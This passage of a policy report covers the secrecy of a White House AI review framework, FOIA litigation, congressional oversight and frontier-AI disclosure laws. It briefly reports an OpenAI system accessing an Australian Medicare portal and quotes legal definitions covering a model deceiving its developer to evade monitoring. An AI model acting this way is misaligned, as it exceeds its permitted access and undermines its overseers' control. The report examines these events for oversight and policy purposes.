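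ONCD's letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That's plausible for the cyber threshold, which a foreign government could study, but less plausible for every sentence of the framework, since some presumably repeat what the published order already states, such as that the review is voluntary. The classification order also forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

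ONCD bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the threat information and defensive measures that companies share under it. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and a list of customers doesn't describe a cyber threat in any ordinary sense. ONCD might answer that companies supplied the names as part of a joint effort to defend important systems. The court would have to decide whether the Act covers the framework and the list.

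The 2015 Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed a stopgap funding bill that would have extended it to 11 December, but the House's version had no extension. Expiry should have little effect on the 30 records, because the latest is from 17 September and the Act continues to protect information that companies shared before it expired. Expiry matters more to GOLD EAGLE, because the Act also shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information. An official said at the programme's launch that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, as Protect Democracy noted in its complaint.

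ONCD also claims Exemption 4 for the partner messages. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Customer lists fit that description well, so this may be ONCD's best argument for withholding the names.

However, the messages also record a government decision. If a company proposes 30 customers and officials approve 20, the proposal is the company's information, but the approval is the government's. Publishing the 20 names would reveal both, but ONCD could instead release the number of approved customers and any reasons that don't identify them.

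Exemption 5 protects internal documents that an agency's opponent in a lawsuit couldn't normally obtain. ONCD claims this protection for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. All three claims are strong for the draft order but weaker for the framework, because the White House announced that the framework was finished and then showed it to companies.

Fortune reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also edited a draft in late July. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat documents as internal when they came from outsiders pursuing their own interests in a water dispute. That precedent would apply most directly to the companies' edits, which aren't among the 30 records, but it could also help Protect Democracy argue that the framework is no longer fully internal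 because officials shared it.

Even when an exemption applies, ONCD must release any separable parts of a record, and it can generally withhold the rest only if it foresees some harm from disclosure or another law forbids the release. ONCD stated in its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) that its response letters confirm it has considered this harm. Protect Democracy had asked in August for an account of how much of each document was exempt and how the exempt parts were distributed. A judge can privately read the records to check ONCD's claim that nothing was separable, and the framework is only seven pages long.

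### The doctrine against secret working law

The argument for releasing the framework also rests on a 1975 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* The retailer Sears wanted memoranda in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board had decided whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The board said the memoranda were internal advice protected by Exemption 5.

The court ruled that the board had to disclose memoranda that told staff not to bring a case, because these ended the matter and were therefore final decisions. Memoranda that told staff to go ahead only began a lawsuit, so the board could keep its legal strategy private. The court reasoned that the public has little need to see ideas an agency considered and rejected, but a strong interest in the reasons and policies it adopted, which the court called the agency's "working law".

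If an adviser writes a memo saying officials should give hospitals priority over banks for early access, the government can usually withhold it as advice. If officials adopt the suggestion and approve partners accordingly, it becomes a rule, and they can't keep it secret just because it began as advice. FOIA separately requires agencies to publish policies they have adopted, even if nobody asks for them.

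On this reasoning, the framework looks much more like working law than the draft order does. It has a final date, officials have presented it to companies, and at least some of the 28 messages came after it was finished. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law because nobody has to follow it. It could also point out that officials were still working with industry in September on how to put it into practice.

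Even if a requester won this argument, the government could still invoke the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover finished documents as well as advice. A district judge limited that privilege in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013). She ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government, and objected to governing by "secret law". The White House shared the AI framework even more widely, with private companies. But officials could still withhold the whole framework if they properly classified it, because the working-law doctrine doesn't override Exemption 1.

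### Unclassified in August, a security secret in October

Whether the framework is classified will probably decide most of the dispute. On 3 August, a White House official spoke about not broadcasting unclassified material. Protect Democracy took this as an acknowledgement that the framework was unclassified, and wrote in its complaint that it wasn't seeking classified information. By October, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was citing national security.

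Officials could have classified the document between those dates. Executive Order 13526 allows this even after a FOIA request, but officials must review each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official must take part in or direct the work. If they did classify it, Protect Democracy could ask what officials had learned since August that made the framework dangerous.

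Perhaps only some passages of the framework were ever classified. It might quote the threshold, which the executive order treats as secret, and otherwise describe paperwork and deadlines. This would fit the White House's position, as reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret. ONCD could then withhold those passages under Exemption 1 but would need other grounds to withhold the rest.

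There may also be two versions, an unclassified one for companies and a fuller one for officials. If so, the company version appears to fall within Protect Democracy's request, but the index doesn't list it separately. Or the official may have been wrong, or may have been talking about government documents in general.

ONCD's phrase "grave damage" makes the earlier briefing harder to explain. The phrase is closer to the standard for top secret information, whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage", than to the standard for secret information, whose release could cause "serious" damage. If the text shown to companies on 4 August had been classified at either level, everyone reading it would have needed a security clearance. The White House stopped people from photographing the text, but it could have done that for an unclassified document too.

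A sworn statement from ONCD on who classified the framework, when and why would settle most of this. The government normally has to provide one when it asks a judge to uphold its exemptions. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If the judge rules against ONCD, the government can appeal, which could delay publication well into 2027 or beyond.

### What Congress can obtain

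FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee can therefore ask for all 30 records even if the exemptions allow agencies to withhold them from the public. It can also demand documents and testimony by subpoena, a legally binding order, and its members can read classified material in secure rooms. A president can still claim executive privilege, and courts may take months or years to resolve the dispute.

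Individual members have much less power, and in 2026 Democrats were in the minority. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for a reply within 30 days (MeriTalk). They acknowledged that officials may have been responding to real dangers, but argued that an administration using powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, must keep Congress "fully apprised" (CyberScoop). They also warned, in a statement from Senator Warner's office (2026), that opaque, case-by-case restrictions could make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable than American ones.

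Republicans have also asked for clearer rules. A letter published by Representative Latta's office called for consistent criteria on when to expand, limit or delay access to powerful models.

In October two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, asked how industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A Chinese article, *共和党斥AI危险论* (李 (Li)), describes their letter more fully. The senators wrote that ONCD's May draft had required a 60-day government review, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and would have let officials block a model with unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, they said the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. It later cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly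 complained to Trump.

The draft order in ONCD's index dates from this period. It might show whether officials still planned a compulsory review on 24 May, and whether government lawyers doubted the government's power to impose one. It could therefore help establish whether the change was made for legal reasons or as a favour to industry. FOIA probably exempts the draft from release, so a congressional committee has a better chance of seeing it than Protect Democracy does.

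Warren and Blumenthal asked for the drafts, records of contacts with companies, and a 31-question survey that ONCD had reportedly sent to industry, along with the replies. They set a deadline of 19 October, but as minority senators they couldn't enforce it.

Members of Congress can't always publicly discuss documents they have seen, or even release their own written complaints in full. The Justice Department describes a 2025 case in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had withheld parts of a letter that Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of the intelligence agencies.

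Committees sometimes publish what they obtain. On 19 November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released export licensing records for AI chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. The records came from the same confidential licensing system that the department used for Anthropic's models in June. A committee with jurisdiction over export controls could ask for the June directive and the list of approved institutions, then decide what it could safely release.

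### Bills that would open the review

Most of the bills lawmakers discussed in 2026 concern what developers must tell the government. Published accounts of the main bills don't mention any requirement that the White House release the existing framework, but several of these bills would make parts of a future review public.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would replace voluntary review with compulsory review. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially changing them. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

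The bill would make the rules more public than the test results. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations, and agencies normally publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and then publish the final text. Small developers could therefore read the procedure at the same time as OpenAI. The NSA would receive the test results, and the account of the bill mentions no duty to publish them.

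Senators were negotiating a different approach in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also discussed involving federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, and letting companies challenge that decision. To defend its decision in court, the government would have to identify its legal basis and give at least some of its reasons. A judge could seal sensitive evidence, but the case's existence and the ruling would usually be public.

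Representative Lori Trahan was also rewriting the Frontier Act and might advance it without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues wrote that the new version would expand reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Unless Congress passes these bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

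### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will chair the committees and control most subpoenas, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested there will be many. Warren is currently the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, so she may soon be able to demand documents that she could only request in October.

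Passing laws will be harder than issuing committee subpoenas, which need neither Trump's signature nor 60 votes in the Senate. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to reach the president, four more than the Democrats have.

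Congress has some leverage over GOLD EAGLE because the information-sharing law needs regular renewal. Members could refuse a long extension until officials showed them the terms on which companies take part. But this would risk letting the law lapse, which could discourage companies from reporting cyber threats.

The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among Democrats on what to pass, but listed safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting among the leading ideas. Democrats also haven't agreed on who should lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, hasn't ruled out a special AI panel, while some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work.

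Congress has also discussed AI in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums where technology executives briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, wrote that the Senate never released a comprehensive public record of the forums. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. If committees examine the framework in private too, lawmakers may finally read it while the small developers who most need to know the rules still cannot.

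## What existing laws require developers to disclose, and to whom

Three states and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish information about the dangers of their models, but Congress has not. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in detail how developers can meet them.

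All these rules involve a written safety policy, which the state laws call a "frontier AI framework". The company writes this document, which is unrelated to the White House's unpublished review framework, so "safety policy" is a less confusing name. The full texts of the state laws are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

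| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; fuller duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
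| What the public gets | Safety policy; a report on each new model | The same, plus a state list of large developers | The same as New York, plus a redacted yearly audit | A summary of training data; summaries of the safety policy and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Full safety policy; detailed model reports; incident reports |
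| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Redaction | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons; the developer must describe what it removed | The same | The same | Developers can remove sensitive commercial details, and details that would weaken safeguards, from published summaries |
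| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York, in the engrossed bill | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | January 2027 for the list of developers; January 2028 for safety policies and audits | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The Illinois fines come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version of the bill, so the final figures could differ.

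The 10²⁶ threshold (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) applies to the total number of calculations used to train a model, including later training. If a company used 9 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the state laws would cover the improved model but not the original.

A developer above that line with revenue of $500 million or less must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish a safety policy or risk assessments. In California and New York, the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

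The American fines are modest for a large developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk a $1 million fine for a first violation, or 0.01% of that revenue, while the European maximum for the same company would be $300 million.

### Public policies and confidential reports

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a safety policy that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies and how it prevents theft of unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put these release disclosures in a system card. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the California and New York requirements for these documents as identical, although only New York's requirement for the policy includes the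 words "in detail".

A large developer can be fined for breaking its policy, but it writes the policy itself, and no official has to approve it. If the policy promises that an outside laboratory will test the safeguards of any model that can break into a company network, and the developer skips the test, the state's attorney general has a clear case. A violation is much harder to prove if the policy promises only "appropriate protections", so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

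A developer can also change its policy, and has 30 days to publish and explain a major change. It could apparently weaken a promise, release a model under the new terms and tell the public up to 30 days later. Outsiders would at least learn about the change, which they couldn't do if an unpublished government rule changed.

Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. Each report contains the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident". Large developers also send officials summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are normally due every three months. California lets the company set another reasonable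 schedule, but in New York the company needs the office's agreement to do so.

All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. California's legislature explained in SB 53 that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the exemption has no end date, so a report could stay secret long after the developer fixes the problem.

Each state will instead send its governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. The reports could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies had them, so a hospital choosing a model couldn't use them to check its supplier's record.

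SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the redacted material, and keep the full version for five years. This description is similar to the Vaughn index that agencies produce in public-records lawsuits, except that developers must provide it when they publish, without being sued. The law doesn't give officials an automatic right to see the full version, so they may have no easy way to check whether a redaction was justified.

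From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety policies and model reports. The auditor can see unredacted material, though the developer may require that it be viewed on secure premises or ban note-taking. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

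Officials, however, have a right only to a redacted copy of the audit, so the auditor could know more than the regulator. The auditor's main task is to check whether the company has complied with its duties, including its own safety policy, which means a company with a weak policy could pass.

California also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not to a newspaper, so they too mostly help information get from the company to officials.

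The EU gives officials more information than California does but, in some respects, gives the public less. When a developer puts a model with systemic risk on the market, the EU AI Office receives the developer's full safety policy and a detailed report. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. California's officials have no comparable right to a detailed report on every model, but the public there is entitled to a summary of each large developer's risk assessments. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risks.

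### Models used only inside a company

The state laws require a public report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A developer can therefore give a model to CAISI for testing, and let its own staff use it for months, without publishing anything about it.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill treated this internal use as of January 2026, and identifies three gaps. Internal use concerned Kwon and Casper because staff may use versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, change software or start training other models, which a customer's chatbot usually can't do.

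**Ambiguous scope.** The California and New York laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word. It could mean ten engineers using a model for a week or a thousand employees relying on it for three months.

This ambiguity matters less because developers have a separate duty to send officials summaries of internal risks, whether or not use is extensive. But that duty applies to "any assessment" the company makes, so a developer that makes few assessments will have little to report.

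The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial development shouldn't qualify. A developer that uses a model only in its California offices could still fall outside the European rules.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a larger gap. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on releasing a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's control, so the ban would have little effect on a company that never released its model.

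A company may assess an internal model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to more tools. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change seemed important. The state laws let the company decide which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. Europe's Code ties new assessments to changes in a model's abilities or tools. This suits a constantly changing system better than a fixed schedule does, but it still relies heavily on the developer's judgement.

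Officials can't ask for records about a system they don't know exists. Customers and researchers can report problems with a model that a company sells, but they can't see one that only the company's staff use. New York's list of developers will help officials find the companies, though not their internal models. California has no such list. The regular summaries that companies write leave out the underlying test data, so officials mostly have to trust them.

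Kwon and Casper conclude that officials in Europe mainly receive the general safety policy for internal models, because developers must submit the detailed reports only when a model goes on the market. But they also say that the Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which would cover most models used internally. If they're right, developers should have to submit the detailed reports for most internal models too, contrary to the first conclusion. Officials or courts may have to settle the question.

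Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, not how companies behave under them. They also somewhat overstate how invisible internal use is, because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal evaluation, and a victim can notice a break-in. But outsiders have no such chance when a model does something dangerous entirely within its developer's network.

The possible remedies have drawbacks. Lawmakers could apply the rules to any internal model that does important work or has access to sensitive systems, but they would still depend on companies to report such uses honestly. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check, though it might miss a dangerous small model or catch a harmless large one. Officials could also inspect companies regularly, as they do American nuclear plants, if they could hire enough qualified inspectors.

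### The Australian Medicare portal

What developers must disclose depends heavily on how the law defines an incident, as a 2026 case shows. In June, an OpenAI system accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

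- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
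- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Access to a health portal doesn't fit the first definition, which concerns access to the model, not the model's access to other systems. Even if the system had read patients' records, that breach of privacy wouldn't be a bodily injury and would be unlikely to cause $1 billion in property damage. The fourth definition is the most likely to apply because it doesn't require harm. OpenAI might have had to report the incident if the system had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitors, but probably not if it had simply followed a link that nobody had blocked.

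| Law | In effect in August 2026? | Would the access alone count? | Who would receive the report | Deadline if it counted and OpenAI learned of it on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 September |
| RAISE Act | No | No | New York's Department of Financial Services | 3 September |
| SB 315 | No | No | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 3 September |
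| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Possibly | The EU AI Office | 5 September |

The last column uses the latest possible date in August on which OpenAI could have discovered the incident. Even with that date, a report on 10 September would have missed every deadline except California's. It would have met California's only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

The European rules come closest to covering the case. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. Developers have five days to report them. But it isn't clear that this breach was serious enough to require a report, or that the AI Act covered this system. If OpenAI had to report it, the report would have gone confidentially to the EU AI Office.

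None of these laws would normally have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The state laws do require a developer to alert a suitable authority, which might be a foreign one, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any other duty to inform Australia would have to come from other laws, including Australia's own.

The case also shows a weakness in deadlines that start with discovery. About two months may have passed between the access in June and OpenAI's learning of it, and none of that time would have counted. New York's reporting rules will be stricter than California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. In Illinois and New York, the time can start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't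 delay its report just by putting off a formal conclusion.

The same definitions leave out other serious events. If criminals stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft under any of the three state laws, even though the thieves could run the model without its safeguards. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would meet the definitions, since its clearest harm was to a company's computer systems.

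### Compliance by December 2026

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in effect during 2026, so it provides the only American evidence so far. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, and a card with the right contents satisfies the law's requirement to report on a new model. But the law probably wasn't OpenAI's main reason for publishing them. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, so the law mainly prevents them from stopping when it becomes inconvenient.

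Outsiders can check whether a developer has a safety policy on its website, whether it published its report by the day it released the model, and whether it explained its redactions. But they can't check whether it sent California an incident report or a summary of internal risks. If no incident becomes public, there may have been none, developers may have reported them all in confidence, or a developer may have failed to report one.

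No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Only California's attorney general can sue for one. The state's first summary of incidents was not yet due, nor was the attorney general's first summary of reports from employees. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have announced a fine.

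New York may gradually require more disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the new office can write its own rules. The law mentions further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. The office could therefore require developers to publish an account of an incident once the danger has passed, without new legislation.

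### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump, who has opposed separate state rules for AI, signed an executive order aimed at them in December 2025. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act only days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law, but overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

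Illinois also passed SB 315 despite the order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the three state laws by early December. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's were still due to take effect in January.

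Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a developer might have 15 days to report an incident to California but 72 hours to report it to New York. The states have tried to limit this duplication. California can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own, and New York can do the same if the developer also sends the state copies of its federal reports. The White House's review framework seems unlikely to qualify because it is unpublished, so states can't readily compare it with their own laws.

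If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers could still publish safety policies and system cards, but no American law specific to frontier AI would require them to. A federal law that kept those duties and set a single deadline for reporting incidents would reduce disclosure much less. The terms of any override therefore matter more than whether the rules are federal or state.

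SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract for secret work required a company to conceal a model's test results, the company might be able to leave them out of its public report. CAISI's testing agreements may not count as such contracts, since the first ones reportedly weren't legally binding.

### What governments do not have to explain

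These laws mainly cover what developers know and do. The EU AI Office must also publish some of its decisions. The state laws require state officials to summarise incidents, but they don't require the federal government to explain why it restricted a model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

SB 53 was already in effect when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026. Such a limited release would normally count as deployment under the law, unless the organisations received the model mainly to evaluate it. If it did count, OpenAI had to publish a report by that date summarising its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that the White House had asked it to limit the release, but the law didn't require it to disclose that request, what changes officials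 wanted or how they approved the organisations.

SB 53 required even less disclosure when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks earlier. The law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but not when it withdraws one or receives a government order. It did not require anyone to tell customers why Fable 5 had stopped working, though Anthropic announced the directive anyway.

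## What publication would change in practice

A law could require officials to publish a short account of every decision to restrict, delay or clear a frontier model. No government appears to have tried this, so the best evidence of its likely effects comes from other fields. Researchers have measured the effects when governments published school grants, town audits, restaurant inspections and death rates among surgeons' patients. Behaviour usually changed, though not always for the better.

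### School grants in Uganda

In the mid-1990s Uganda's central government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil to cover costs other than wages. The money went through the districts, where officials and local politicians kept most of it. A survey of 250 schools showed that the average school received 24% of its grant in 1995 and that most received nothing. The government then began printing the monthly payments to each district in the newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could ask where the money was. By 2001 the average school received 82% of its grant.

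Reinikka and Svensson (2005), in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, studied the newspapers' contribution by comparing schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about how the government calculated the grant and when it paid. Their schools also recovered more of the money after the campaign began.

The campaign became a famous success story, but Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argued that it got too much credit. In the same years the government stopped sending districts a single lump sum, paid each grant into a separate bank account and abolished school fees. Foreign donors also made their aid depend on better monitoring. The average rise was 58 percentage points, and schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without. The campaign may have helped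 schools without newspapers too, because district officials couldn't be sure which head teachers knew about the money, so its full effect is unknown. Reinikka and Svensson once estimated that it explained nearly 75% of the improvement, but they later dropped the figure.

The total grant had also roughly quadrupled, so although officials were taking a much smaller share, Hubbard estimates that the amount they diverted fell by only 12% after inflation. A replication study, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced the diversion of grants. It also found that more children enrolled, but could not confirm the original claim that pupils learned more.

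Hubbard cites an evaluation of a related grant for school buildings, which found that disclosure worked only where people were literate and assertive enough to act on what they read. Poorer communities were easier to buy off.

### Town audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each town, checking accounts, inspecting building work and talking to residents. The government then posted a summary online and sent it to the media.

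Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 towns whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. Auditors reported on some towns before the vote and on others afterwards. A lottery had decided the timing, so Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors with equally bad reports and see what difference publication made.

Publishing audits before the vote made no significant difference to mayors' chances of re-election on average, but it had large effects in both directions depending on what the audits found. Publication cut a mayor's chances by 7 percentage points when the audit found two violations linked to corruption, and by almost 14 points when it found three. Local radio made the effects stronger. In towns with a station, a mayor with two violations lost 11 points, while a mayor with none gained 17, so honest officials could benefit from disclosure.

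Voters didn't need to understand public accounting to use these reports, because the auditors had done the technical work and radio presenters could explain the findings in a sentence. One report described a town that had paid R$5 million for a road worth about R$1 million. It later emerged that the builder had given the mayor's family an apartment.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. It estimated that most of the reduction in corruption came from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election. A public account of an AI release decision would similarly have less effect if no court, inspector or congressional committee could act on a bad decision.

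### Restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display them in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Before the grades, better hygiene had not increased a restaurant's revenue.

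They also reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning and similar illnesses fell by 20%, but this result is now in serious doubt. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. They had shown in an earlier version of the paper that admissions then fell sharply even in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply defending the finding when the comparison was with the rest of California as a whole, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant.

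Better scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner, because inspectors may have become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An agency that published only a pass or fail for each AI model could face the same pressure, especially from a company about to launch a product.

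Voluntary disclosure also leaves large gaps. When Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to disclose their grades, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016). Presentation matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) found that consumers responded to hygiene scores posted on a website, and responded more when the site added a prominent alert.

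Leslie warned against copying the grades everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that if health insurers received grades, they might change their behaviour to earn good ones even where the criteria didn't suit them.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Something similar had already happened in American hospitals. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added each surgeon's rate in 1992, when Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see warning signs that the data leave out, so they could improve their scores by refusing risky patients. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier patients.

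*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) tested this with records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. The study included heart attack patients who never had surgery, because surgeons could choose whom to operate on but had little influence over who had a heart attack. After the report cards, patients in the two states had more bypass operations than the trend elsewhere predicted, but the whole increase was among healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

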